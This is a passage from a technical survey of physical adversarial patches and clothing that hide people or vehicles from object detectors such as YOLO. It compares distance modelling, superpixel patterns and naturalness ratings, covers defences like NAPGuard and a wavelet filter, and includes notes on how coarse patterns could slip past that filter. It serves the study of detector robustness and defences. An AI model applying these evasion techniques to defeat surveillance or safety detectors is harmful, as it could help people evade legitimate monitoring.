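A close camera may also see only part of the patch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify this problem, along with blur at long range, in *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks*. They use a self-similar pattern, in which parts resemble the whole, so a partial view could still contain something like the full design.

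### The test from 3.5 to 41 metres

In the physical test, three people, each in a different place, held patches measuring 72 by 50 cm at seven distances, with about 30 photographs at each distance. An attack succeeded if YOLOv5 produced no person box that both had confidence above 0.5 and sufficiently overlapped the person.

| Patch | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random coloured blocks | 5% |
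| Naturalistic patch | 19% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method without the converter or the near-far remedy | 22% |
| T-SEA | 42% |
| Converter only | 65% |
| Converter and near-far remedy | 74% |

The converter produced most of the improvement, adding 43 points. That gain is too large to attribute to chance, but the converter combines haze, blur and colour, so the gain can't be credited to blur alone. The near-far remedy added 9 points, a less certain gain because the two digital patches that differed only in their starting pattern were 13 points apart.

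Adding more random variation did not make up for an inaccurate camera model. Cheng and colleagues scaled the random changes in colour and noise in an earlier T-shirt attack by factors of 1, 3 and 10, and average success fell from 22% to 10% and then 8%. Distance removes fine detail in a predictable way, whereas random noise disturbs coarse and fine detail alike, so the pattern was optimized for the wrong kind of image degradation.

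The average of 74% hides an unexpected weakness at close range. A second test used eight other distances:

| Distance | 5 m | 9 m | 15 m | 21 m | 28 m | 38 m | 45 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the patch | 39% | 41% | 98% | 93% | 97% | 73% | 65% | 100% |
| No patch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 29% | 98% |

The patch nearly always worked at 15 to 28 metres, but below 10 metres it failed more than half the time. At 50 metres YOLOv5 missed almost everyone, so the 100% there is meaningless. The method moved the patch's best range further away but did not make it equally effective at all distances. An average over distances also depends on which distances the researchers choose, and only two of these eight are below 10 metres.

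The digital simulation predicted the printed results well on average, giving 73% for the full method and 28% for the T-shirt attack, compared with 74% and 22% in print. The patch also worked with two other phones (68% and 72%), so it did not depend closely on the camera used to fit the converter. Its coarse structure alone did not make it transfer reliably to other detectors, and it reached only 26 to 63% on six of them. Optimizing a patch on two versions of the detector Mask R-CNN helped a great deal. That patch reached 75 to 87% on the five detectors not used to make it, including 79% on YOLOv5, which is more than the patch designed for YOLOv5 achieved.

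Clothing made the same way averaged 76% attack success from the front and back, compared with 37% for the repeating texture of Hu, Huang and colleagues. However, the pattern contained small human-like shapes, and YOLOv5 sometimes drew a person box around one of them. Such a box overlaps too little with the wearer to count as a detection, so the usual rule counts the frame as a success for the attack. When Cheng and colleagues removed the overlap requirement, the average fell to 38%. An alarm that responds to any person box would therefore catch these wearers more often than the 76% figure suggests. Clothes designed for two other detectors had no such shapes and lost at most 6 points when the requirement was removed.

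In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) partly tested which simulated changes matter. They rebuilt real scenes as 3D models, inserted fixed patches meant to make a classifier output a chosen label, and rendered them from many distances and angles. Optimizing over changes in scale, rotation and perspective greatly widened the range in which a patch worked. Optimizing over only blur, noise and JPEG compression left success near zero at most distances and angles. Combining both sets of changes worked over a wider range of distances than the geometric changes alone. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose converter combines blur with large changes in size.

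The renderings are least reliable at long range, however. When the camera faced the patch from more than 3 metres away, the success rate was 42% in renderings but 25% in photographs of the real patch. The renderings may therefore understate how much fine detail is lost with distance, and so understate the value of coarse patterns.

### Superpixels: flat regions with hard edges

Bagley and colleagues make patterns coarse by forcing neighbouring pixels to share a colour. A clustering algorithm called SLIC assigns each pixel to a region, or superpixel, by a distance that combines position and colour:

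$$D = \sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2}$$

where $D_s$ is how far the pixel lies from the region's centre, $D_c$ is how much its colour differs from the region's average, and $\omega$ sets the balance. Every pixel then takes its region's average colour. With two regions, a row of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 becomes 0.15, 0.15, 0.85, 0.85. The faint variation disappears and the hard edge stays.

Earlier superpixel attacks clustered pixels once, before optimization. Bagley and colleagues cluster again at every step, so the regions can change as the pattern develops. Backpropagating through the clustering gives every pixel the average gradient of its region. This gradient treats the boundaries as fixed, so it contains no information about where they should move. Boundaries shift only when the colours have changed enough for the next clustering to group the pixels differently.

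The results below are from digital tests on YOLOv2, the detector used for optimization. The earlier patch is by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé.

| Patch | AP |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.23% |
| Earlier method without its penalty on unprintable colours | 44.60% |
| Patch clustered only after optimization | 30.64% |
| Earlier patch | 24.97% |
| Superpixel patch, 4,000 regions | 22.23% |
| Superpixel patch, 3,600 regions | 16.28% |

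Clustering during optimization clearly beats clustering afterwards, but it is harder to tell whether it beats the earlier patch. Removing the penalty on unprintable colours should have made the earlier method's task easier, yet AP rose by almost 20 points, which means the attack got weaker. If that is mostly variation between runs, leads of 3 and 9 points mean little. Bagley and colleagues also tried up to 216 combinations of settings and don't explain why they reported these two. The 3,600-region patch was much the stronger of the two on YOLOv2, but on average across seven other detectors it was barely better than the earlier patch (59.0% against 60.2%).

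Both reported patches used a total variation penalty, although it made a negligible difference in digital tests. Total variation permits hard edges as well as smooth colour gradients, but Bagley and colleagues say that, unlike superpixels, it produces only smooth gradients.

The number of regions mattered more. Attacks with fewer than about 1,000 regions were ineffective, and adding regions beyond that brought no further improvement. A square patch with 1,000 equal regions has about 32 across, enough for 16 light-dark cycles, and one with 3,600 has 60 across, enough for 30 cycles. On a 40 cm patch, the camera in the earlier example would halve the contrast of 16 cycles at about 4.7 metres and of 30 cycles at 2.5 metres. Individual regions are therefore too small to explain success at long range, which must depend on larger shapes made of many regions.

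The threshold of 1,000 probably reflects this method rather than a general limit on coarse patterns. At 38 metres, Cheng and colleagues' patch would cover only about 250 pixels in the same camera, yet it hid 73% of people.

### Testing with a screen and cardboard cut-outs

To compare patches fairly, Bagley and colleagues put a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a room with controlled lighting. The screen can show each patch in exactly the same place, which removes differences in pose, printing and position. They used a black screen and a patch of random noise as baselines, and measured the detector's highest score in each frame at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at various angles.

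The superpixel patches lowered the score more than the earlier patch at most distances. All the optimized patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, but the results were erratic, with large spikes at some distances. Bagley and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as ambient lighting and losses in the imaging process, also affect how well a patch works. Ordinary physical tests control these conditions far less and often use only a few distances, so similar spikes could make their results misleading.

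Testing on a screen also leaves out some of the losses that occur with a printed patch, because a screen emits light and involves no ink or paper. The measure is the average score rather than a success rate, so a lower result does not necessarily mean that the detector missed anyone.

In tests with real people, the superpixel patch and the earlier one both worked only some of the time. Bagley and colleagues also tried the patches physically on other detectors, and say the results "were not good enough to be reported", although the digital transfer scores looked respectable. If other groups leave out similar failures without saying so, the published record makes patches look more transferable than they are.

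### Coarse shapes matter more than soft edges

Hard edges do little harm at a distance because the camera softens them anyway. In the earlier example, a 40 cm patch at 20 metres is 20 pixels wide, so each pixel covers 2 cm. Replacing every hard edge with a gradient 2 cm wide would raise the total blur at the edge from a standard deviation of 1 pixel to 1.04, so the two versions would look almost identical in a photograph. Making the shapes smaller has a far larger effect, as the earlier comparison of 2-cycle and 5-cycle patterns showed.

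In these experiments, the largest gain came from simulating what a distant camera resolves, while penalties on pixel differences added little. Yuan and Zhang found that raising the total variation weight from zero to twice its default improved success slightly at some distances but barely changed the range over which a patch worked. None of these groups ran the direct test of printing the same coarse design with hard and soft edges and photographing both versions at increasing distances.

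## Whether the patterns escape people and automated filters

A pattern that still fools a detector at 40 metres can be obvious to people nearby, or to software that scans images for patches. Many papers claim that their patterns look natural but don't test the claim. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks, 20 of which called their attacks natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim. The number without an experiment may be higher, because the survey's supplementary materials list an evaluation method for only six of the 20.

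### Ratings of camouflaged cars

Li and colleagues compared five attacks on the same car in the driving simulator CARLA. Three of them use an ordinary picture to constrain the pattern: AdvCam, the camouflage of Huang and colleagues (UPC), and the dual attention suppression attack of Wang and colleagues (DAS). CAMOU and MeshAdv do not. The baselines were a plain car and a car painted with harmless pictures. Each of the seven designs appeared in 384 combinations of background, lighting, distance and camera angle, for a total of 2,688 images.

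The 126 participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 22. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Plain cars averaged 3.93. The highest-rated attack, MeshAdv, which is one of the two that don't use a picture, averaged 2.77, so all five attacks looked clearly less natural than an ordinary car.

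Li and colleagues asked participants whether each picture was "natural and beautiful", which combines two qualities, since a rusty car can be natural without being beautiful. Raters also disagreed a lot. Their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.34 after the researchers removed the ratings that fitted worst with the rest. If 0.34 describes single raters, the average of ten people's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.84, so the comparison between designs would be much more reliable than any one person's rating.

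These scores may not apply to clothing. People see pictures on T-shirts every day but on cars only occasionally, so the gap in scores between an adversarial shirt and an ordinary printed one could be smaller.

### Viewing conditions change the ranking

Replacing the original pictures with a cat raised the ratings of UPC, AdvCam and DAS modestly, by 5 to 8%. In a follow-up with 28 people, half picked a flower, a bird and a cat as the pictures that looked most natural on their own. The other half picked a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu as the pictures that would look most natural on a car. How natural a picture looks therefore depends partly on where it appears.

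Viewing conditions mattered more and changed ratings by up to 34.73%. Cars looked more natural from further away and in brighter light, and the camera angle also affected ratings. Distance probably helps because less of the pattern's detail is visible, but the study covered only distances of 5 to 10 metres.

UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from some angles, so a paper that tests a single view could accurately report either order. Li and colleagues propose a short protocol with ten images per pattern, taken from several angles. They fix the distance at 5 metres because they say any distance gives the same result, which contradicts their own finding at 10 metres.

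Participants gave lower naturalness ratings to images in which their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that designers could improve naturalness by steering the gaze elsewhere, but the correlation doesn't establish this, since an odd pattern could both attract the eye and lower the rating. DAS is designed to evade human attention, yet participants' gaze did not differ detectably between its cars and those of the other attacks.

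### Replacing the raters with a model

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Li and colleagues trained a network called Dual Prior Alignment (DPA) to predict them. For each image it estimates the probability $p_\ell$ of each rating $\ell$ and returns the average:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \ell\, p_\ell$$

Probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the ratings 1 to 5 give a score of 2.7. The network is trained to match both the average and the spread of the human ratings. It is also trained to produce an attention map that resembles the recorded gaze, which is meant to stop it from relying on irrelevant background details.

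The rank correlation between DPA's scores and human ratings was 0.75 on simulated images held out from training. But those images showed the same attacks as the training images, so the network could do well partly by recognizing each attack. The correlation was 0.55 for attacks left out of training, and 0.43 on 504 real photographs, which are mostly useful as a test of printed patterns on a toy car. For new printed patterns, the correlation is likely to be closer to the last two figures.

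In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) replace most human ratings with scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. To develop their camouflage method, UYE, they prompt GPT-4o to find the object, describe it and score its naturalness, and they include reference examples such as a plain purple bus (scored 10) and a car with a colourful pattern (scored 0). They collected 5,000 scored images and trained a smaller network to predict the scores. Unlike GPT-4o, the smaller network provides gradients, so the optimizer can adjust the camouflage to raise the predicted score.

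GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of 20 volunteers. The uncertainty is large because the correlation is based on only seven pairs of scores, one for each camouflage method. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.99. GPT-4o also gave higher scores than the volunteers did to the designs they rated lowest, such as CAMOU, which received 3.6 from GPT-4o and 1.6 from the volunteers.

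The main results also include the share of attention that DeepGaze, a model of where people look, predicts the vehicle will receive. The table compares this share with the two kinds of naturalness score. DAC is another camouflage method designed to fool both people and detectors, and the generated patch is by Hu, Kung and colleagues.

| Design | GPT-4o's score | Predicted gaze on the vehicle | Volunteers' score |
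|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted vehicle | 5.23 | 0.244 | – |
| UYE | 5.86 | 0.360 | 6.02 |
| DAC | 5.10 | 0.340 | 6.13 |
| UPC | 4.95 | 0.336 | 5.83 |
| Generated patch | 4.98 | 0.349 | 3.50 |
| DAS | 4.02 | 0.396 | 2.55 |

GPT-4o rates UYE as more natural than an unpainted vehicle, while DeepGaze predicts that it attracts almost 50% more attention. GPT-4o's high score is weak evidence because UYE's optimizer was trained to score well with an imitation of GPT-4o. The volunteers' ratings are better evidence, and they put UYE level with DAC. But these ratings are not very stable, since the generated patch scored 5.4 in an earlier survey with the same set-up and 3.5 in this one.

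An ablation shows the difference between the two measures even more clearly. With no penalty for departing from the background-matching pattern, adding the trained evaluator raised GPT-4o's score from 3.78 to 6.32 but barely changed predicted gaze (0.395 to 0.393). DeepGaze is also only a model, but on this evidence the naturalness score does not measure what a passer-by would notice.

### Noticing a pattern without being asked

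A naturalness rating does not directly measure whether a pattern escapes notice or suspicion. The rater has been told to look at the car, while a passer-by may never look at it. A pattern can also be noticed without raising suspicion, as when a passer-by sees a colourful shirt and thinks nothing of it.

Most user studies tell people what to look for. Lin and colleagues had participants choose the more natural of two patches. *IAP* (2025) set a harder test for its near-invisible digital patches by asking 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds which image in each pair, if either, was adversarial. They identified 4.2% of the *IAP* patches and 94.5% of those from an older method. People who are looking for a patch should find more than people who aren't, so the 4.2% is strong evidence of stealth, but only for faint changes on a screen.

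Studies of road objects test what people take an object to be, as well as how it looks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked 121 people about images meant to be read as a traffic sign by a machine but not by a person. Only 21% saw its own designs as a normal sign. It attributes their inconspicuous look to elements such as pandas, which make them resemble street art. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) used a better control, comparing an adversarially shaped traffic cone with a normal cone and two broken ones. The broken cones help show how much oddness people tolerate in real life. People accepted the adversarial cone as valid at least as often as the normal one.

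*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) comes closest to testing whether people notice a pattern unprompted. It used road patches with dirt-like grey patterns to mislead automated steering. The researchers asked 100 drivers, who did not know that the study concerned security, to imagine that the car was steering itself. They showed the drivers the view at five moments as the patch approached and asked each time whether they would take over. Even for the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the attack began to work. For the two fainter patterns, the takeover rate at 2.5 seconds or more before the attack succeeded was similar to that for a plain road patch, at under 15%.

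The survey measures whether drivers would act, and drivers can notice a dirty patch without taking the wheel. The paper infers that more than 75% of participants did not find the pattern suspicious enough to affect their driving. That is reasonable, but a pedestrian might still report the patch. Participants also knew from the introduction that the survey was about road patches and scratches, so they had a reason to look at the road surface.

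*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) found the opposite for a printed patch from earlier research, with 80% of participants saying they would take over driving if they saw it. The two results don't conflict, because the patches and questions differed, but they support few general claims about physical patches.

None of these studies tests whether people notice an adversarial shirt while doing something else. To test this directly, researchers could show participants a video of a busy street, give them an unrelated task such as counting bicycles, and then ask what they remember about people's clothes. Some people in the video should wear ordinary printed shirts for comparison. If 30% of participants remember the adversarial shirt and 28% remember a band T-shirt, the pattern is about as stealthy as normal clothing.

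### Why filters look for sharp and busy regions

Software can examine every frame without getting bored, but it needs a measurable sign of a patch. Unconstrained optimization tends to fill patches with strong, fine detail, so a filter called Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and another, Jedi, looks for high entropy. The entropy of a small window of the image is usually

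$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pixels with value $v$. A window of 16 pixels with 16 different shades has an entropy of 4 bits. Sorting the shades into a smooth ramp removes the sharp differences but leaves the entropy at 4 bits, because the formula ignores position. A black-and-white checkerboard has the sharpest possible edges and an entropy of only 1 bit. A smooth pattern might therefore pass a gradient filter and fail an entropy filter.

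Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, where they attacked defences with full knowledge of how they work. Adding smoothness to the attack's loss easily got past LGS, while Jedi held up better. They explain that Jedi is harder to evade because lowering a patch's entropy also weakens its attack. The ramp example suggests another reason, that a smoothness penalty may leave much of the entropy in place. Still, the jointly optimized clothes of Zhang, Hu and colleagues got past an entropy filter in most frames.

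### BlurNet and the first adaptive tests

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019), an early defence, targeted the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. Blurring the whole image had a limited effect because the stickers are large blocks of solid colour. But the stickers caused sharp spikes in the output of the classifier's first layer, so Raju and Lipasti blurred that output instead. A blur five pixels wide cut the success rate of existing attack images from 90% to 67.5% when applied to the image, and to 17.5% when applied to the first layer's output. Blurring the first layer's output also cut accuracy on clean signs from 100% to 87.5%.

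They then trained classifiers to have smooth first-layer outputs, using penalties that included total variation. Against an attacker with full access to the model, training with the total variation penalty cut the success rate for the attacker's best target class from 90% to 17.5%.

Raju and Lipasti restricted adversarial stickers to low frequencies, as Sharma and colleagues had done for digital perturbations. This raised the attack's success rate from 47.5% to 75% against a classifier with a trained five-pixel filter, which is early evidence that a coarse pattern can get past a defence designed to remove fine detail.

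They did not report this attack on the total variation version. Instead, they gave the attacker the defence's own smoothness penalty, and the success rate reached only 20%. The changes to the signs in that test were about a fifth as large as in the ordinary attack, so the extra penalty may have weakened the attacker. The test set also had only 40 images, so each success adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate.

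### Filters that learn what patches look like

Newer defences often train a network to find patches. The table uses results from Zheng and colleagues for NAPGuard, one of the best of these networks, which was designed to handle natural-looking patches. The last column shows how closely the area NAPGuard flagged matched the real patch, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Patch | AP without defence | AP with NAPGuard | Match with the patch |
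|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, undisguised | 33.9% | 74.4% | 65% |
| T-SEA, undisguised | 36.6% | 79.2% | 77% |
| Hu, Kung and colleagues, natural-looking | 73.5% | 81.3% | 11% |
| Lin and colleagues, natural-looking | 71.2% | 74.0% | 35% |

NAPGuard mostly failed to locate the natural-looking patches. It recovered about 67% of the AP lost to T-SEA, but only about 29% of the AP lost to the patches of Hu and colleagues, for which SAC, another trained patch-finder, recovered nothing. NAPGuard's raw gains in AP on the natural-looking patches were also small, but that alone would not prove the failure, because these patches did less damage and left less to repair.

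Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency content between natural and undisguised patches, which counts against the usual explanation that natural patches hide their high frequencies better. In a comparison based on a neural network's features, however, the undisguised patches resembled one another more than they resembled the natural ones. A filter trained mainly on undisguised patches would then miss a patch that looks like a dog simply because its training data included no patches like it.

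Results from retraining support this account. After training on 94 varied patches, NAPGuard raised AP from 71.4% to 85.7% for the patches of Lin and colleagues. The training set included natural-looking patches, so the gain doesn't show that the filter would catch a new style. Results were mixed for two kinds of patch absent from the training set. Against one of them, retraining raised AP from 4% to 71% with SAC, but only from 18% to 22% with another defence, Ad-YOLO.

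*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) also found that filters using features from the convolutional network VGG16 worked best on patches they were trained on, with accuracies near 99%, while filters using features from a vision transformer worked better on new patches.

### A filter that checks several scales

Because a trained filter depends on the examples it was trained on, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) returned to a fixed measurement in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Their Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) uses a wavelet transform, which measures contrast at several scales and, unlike a Fourier transform, also records where in the image the contrast occurs.

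The transform takes blocks of four pixels, with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below them. For each block it computes an overall brightness $A$ and a left-right difference $D$:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d), \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c)$$

A flat block has $D = 0$, and a block with a black left half and a white right half has $D = 1$. Two similar formulas measure vertical and diagonal differences. The values of $A$ form an image half as wide, and the program repeats the process on this image to measure coarser contrast. ASD uses three levels, blurs any region where the contrast at some level exceeds a threshold, and passes the result to the detector.

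Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial pattern with 16 random crops from ordinary photographs. The patterns were patches by Thys and colleagues and crops of the repeating clothing texture by Hu, Huang and colleagues. Both had much higher wavelet values than the ordinary crops at the five finest of six levels, but at the coarsest level the patches were no different. The comparison left out natural-looking patches. Random crops are also an easy baseline because many parts of a photograph are plain, and ordinary printed shirts would be a harder test. Mistaking a harmless shirt print for an attack does little damage here, since the detector can usually still find a person whose shirt is blurred.

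Detecting contrast is not enough on its own, so the full defence combines ASD with an adversarially trained detector. Zhang and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with three attacks that account for ASD. One computes gradients through the whole defence, another also penalizes high wavelet values, and the last keeps every pixel close to mid-grey so that there is too little contrast for the filter to detect. The table gives the detector's AP, so higher numbers mean a better defence.

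| Attack on the defence | ASD alone | ASD with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the defence | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Penalty on wavelet values | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Pixels close to mid-grey | 58.8% | 92.7% |

Adversarial training alone gave an AP of 55.5% against this kind of patch, so the two parts clearly help each other.

Zhang and colleagues tested the combined defence on five existing natural-looking patches by Hu, Kung and colleagues, and AP stayed at 89.62% or higher. The defence therefore works against patches designed without knowledge of it, but without a result for adversarial training alone, it is unclear whether the wavelet filter (ASD) detected them. In videos of people wearing the camouflage clothing of Hu, Chu and colleagues, ASD alone raised AP only from 6% to 19%, while adversarial training alone raised it to 100%. This suggests that adversarial training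 may account for most of the defence's success.

The same camouflage did much better when Zhang and colleagues optimized it against the combined defence in simulation. It lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 54.64%, the lowest of the four patch and clothing attacks they tried on that detector. The camouflage's limited set of colours keeps its wavelet values low. On YOLOv8, the older LGS filter combined with adversarial training defended against it better than ASD did (60% versus 53%).

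The filter may miss very coarse patterns. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change to the pixels produces small wavelet values, then argue as if the converse were true, so that any pattern the filter misses must be faint enough for adversarial training to handle. But a large white rectangle changes its pixels a great deal, and its wavelet values are zero everywhere except at its edges. At the paper's threshold, a horizontal fade from black to white passes the filter if it is longer than about 24 pixels. The filter also works on a greyscale copy of the image, so it can't detect a pattern whose colours differ but have the same brightness.

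The attack that penalizes wavelet values could in principle have found such patterns, but it still left AP at 88%. This is somewhat reassuring, although the paper describes only one penalty weight. Zhang and colleagues did not search an image generator for natural-looking patches that beat the combined defence, or print any pattern optimized against it.

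## What stealth costs in attack success, measured from 2023 to 2026

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the natural-looking patches that got past trained filters were much weaker attacks even without a filter. Disguising a patch limits the patterns a designer can use, and a perfect search can never find a stronger attack by choosing from fewer patterns. Real searches are imperfect and optimize patches against a simulation instead of a camera, so the disguise's actual effect on attack success has to be measured.

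### Why a disguise should cost something, and when it may not

Let $S$ be the set of all patterns that fit on the patch, $R$ the smaller set that would pass for a picture of a dog, and $L(P)$ the attack loss of a pattern $P$. Then

$$\min_{P \in R} L(P)\ \ge\ \min_{P \in S} L(P)$$

because every pattern in $R$ is also in $S$. The best dog can at most equal the best pattern overall.

Many methods use a penalty instead of a fixed set. They minimize $L + \lambda N$, where $N$ measures how unnatural the patch looks. Suppose patch 1 is the best at a weight $\lambda_1$ and patch 2 is the best at a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each then does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

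$$L_1 + \lambda_1 N_1 \le L_2 + \lambda_1 N_2, \qquad L_2 + \lambda_2 N_2 \le L_1 + \lambda_2 N_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(N_2 - N_1) \le 0$, so patch 2 is at least as natural as patch 1. The left-hand inequality then gives $L_1 \le L_2$, so patch 2 is no stronger than patch 1.

All this concerns the best patterns, and optimizers rarely find them. If a search over $R$ falls short of the best loss by $e_R$ and a search over $S$ by $e_S$, an experiment measures

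$$\Big(\min_{R} L - \min_{S} L\Big) + (e_R - e_S)$$

The first bracket is the true loss in attack success from the disguise and is never negative, while the second can have either sign. If the search gets stuck among a few pictures of dogs, the loss looks larger than it is. If the full set is harder to search, the disguise can seem to help. For example, when Lapid and colleagues searched without gradients, patches from a generator's codes were far stronger than patches from raw pixels.

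The argument also depends on the loss being what matters, but the designer wants the patch to succeed on camera. A restriction that removes detail a camera would lose anyway can weaken a patch in simulation but strengthen it in print. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found that patterns laid out around a vehicle worked best in digital tests, but patches on the vehicle were generally more effective once deployed, because small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb the relation between a vehicle and its surroundings. Among the weights the study tested for a printability penalty, an intermediate one gave the best balance.

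### MVPatch: the same attack with and without a picture

*MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the cleanest digital measurements. Its patches are trained to resemble a chosen picture. The attack loss is the average confidence of five YOLO detectors, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared difference between patch and picture. The team made patches with nine values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 and tested them on those five detectors and three others.

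The naturalness score combines two measures of similarity to the picture, scaled so that the picture itself scores 100 and plain grey or random noise scores 0. The table gives some of the results.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Naturalness score | Mean mAP over eight detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.59 | 32.30% |
| 1.5 | 56.77 | 34.39% |
| 1.75 | 62.48 | 33.13% |
| 2.5 | 76.08 | 36.63% |
| 3 | 81.01 | 39.69% |
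| The picture, not optimized | 100 | 65.70% |

At the lowest weight, the patch lowered mAP by 33 points more than the harmless picture did. At the highest weight, the difference was 26 points, so the closer resemblance reduced the patch's effect by about a fifth. The trend is not perfectly steady, with mAP dipping by up to 1.3 points in places where the loss could not fall if the search were perfect. These dips give a rough idea of the noise.

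The score measures resemblance to one picture, and people may judge naturalness differently. Zhou and colleagues asked 20 participants, who generally found patches more natural above a score of 75 but noticed little improvement as the score rose further. The team therefore used a weight of 2.5. Raising it to 3 would have weakened the attack by another 3 points of mAP for a difference that people barely see.

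They also ran the attack with $\lambda = 0$, which removes the picture altogether. Splitting their results by detector gives these averages:

| Patch | Five detectors used in the optimization | Three other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | 16.9% | 39.4% |
| First picture, $\lambda = 2.5$ | 25.0% | 44.1% |
| Second picture, $\lambda = 2.5$ | 28.9% | 45.6% |

The disguise weakened the attack by 8 to 12 points on the detectors used in the optimization and by 5 to 6 points on the others. The transferability score, which reflects how much more a patch lowers mAP than grey and random squares do, fell from 64.47 without a picture to 56.83 and 52.82 with one. The score pools all eight detectors, so it mixes white-box and transfer results.

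With the dog patches of Hu and colleagues, the gap to an undisguised patch grew in transfer instead of shrinking. But that comparison was between two different methods, each optimized on a single detector. The MVPatch comparison changes only the penalty, so it is better evidence about the disguise itself, though it still rests on very few patches. Averaged over all eight detectors, the two disguised patches in this test scored 32.2% and 35.2%, while the one in the weight test scored 36.6% at the same weight.

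### MVPatch on camera at 1 to 4 metres

In the physical test, volunteers held an iPad showing the patch against their chests, 1 to 4 metres from a phone camera and at several angles. An image counted as a success if the patch changed YOLOv2's result at a confidence threshold of 0.75. This rule is lenient because a person detected with a score of 0.7 counts as undetected.

| Patch | Success rate on camera |
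|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 5.0% |
| Hu and colleagues' natural-looking patches (two designs) | 8.3% and 19.4% |
| Thys and colleagues' undisguised patch | 13.6% |
| MVPatch (two designs) | 22.6% and 26.3% |

On screen, the undisguised patch was far stronger, leaving YOLOv2 at 4.69%, compared with 30 and 32% for the disguised MVPatches. On camera, the disguised patches were stronger. This may be because MVPatch came from an attack on five detectors and the undisguised patch from an attack on only one. Zhou and colleagues did not test an undisguised version of MVPatch on camera, which would have isolated the effect of the disguise.

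Distance mattered more than the choice of patch. Facing the camera at 1 metre, MVPatch succeeded in 72% of images and the undisguised patch in 63%. At 2 metres, MVPatch fell to about 40%. The iPad used to display the patches is smaller than the patches other groups print on shirts, so the pattern covers fewer pixels at each distance, and a screen involves no printing. Even so, the result is consistent with the 19% that Cheng and colleagues measured for a naturalistic patch at 3.5 to 41 metres.

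### The prompt-guided patch

Instead of a picture, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*, start from a description of the surroundings, such as "a picture full of leaf-like green colors". They search the starting noise of a diffusion model with the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{attack} + \beta L_{prompt} + \gamma L_{latent}$$

$L_{prompt}$ compares the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image draws on each word of the prompt, with those of the original image. $L_{latent}$ penalizes changes to the finished image's latent code. The penalty for a number in the code that has changed by $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which rises fastest near $d = 0.7$ and is almost flat beyond 2. It therefore resists moderate changes but does little to reverse large ones.

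Li and colleagues made a series of patches against YOLOv5, lowering $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together for each new patch. High weights gave natural-looking patches with weaker attacks, and lowering them improved the attack significantly while the patches still looked acceptable. Results levelled off between weights of 10 and 0.25 and weights of 5 and 0.1, so they chose 5 and 0.1. This is the trade-off expected from the formal argument, but because both weights changed at once, the test doesn't separate the effects of the two losses.

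The finished patches were about as strong as earlier natural-looking ones. Across six detectors attacked directly, they reduced average mAP to 27.1%, compared with 28.7% for Guesmi and colleagues' method and 34.2% for Hu and colleagues' method. They were the strongest on only three of the six. On YOLOv5, they reduced mAP to 16.0%, while Hu's method reduced it to 6.0%. The comparison didn't include an undisguised patch, so it doesn't show how much the disguise weakens the attack overall.

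A long-sleeved shirt covered with repeats of the pattern did much better, evading YOLOv5 in 94% of frames on average. Li and colleagues filmed it in a lobby, a hallway, a wood and a lawn, with the wearer facing the camera, turned away, sideways and waving. They don't report the camera distance or confidence threshold. The shirt's pattern also covers much more of the wearer than a single patch would, so this figure is weak evidence of how a leaf-like patch compares with MVPatch's 26%.

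Ten people rated how well nine shirts matched a green natural background, on a scale from 1 to 7. The leaf-like shirt averaged 5.56, and the next best averaged 3.00. Its prompt was written to match greenery, whereas the other methods were not designed for that. The same shirt may blend in poorly in a lobby.

### Diff-NAT: letting the search choose the subject

Natural-looking patches may be weak partly because researchers narrow the search too much by deciding in advance what the patch must show, such as a dog. Lin and colleagues found a hint of this in an ablation. When they dropped the text prompt during optimization, the patch stopped looking natural, but AP on YOLOv4-tiny fell only from 8.45% to 8.21%. The attack barely improved, so something other than the prompt must have been limiting that search.

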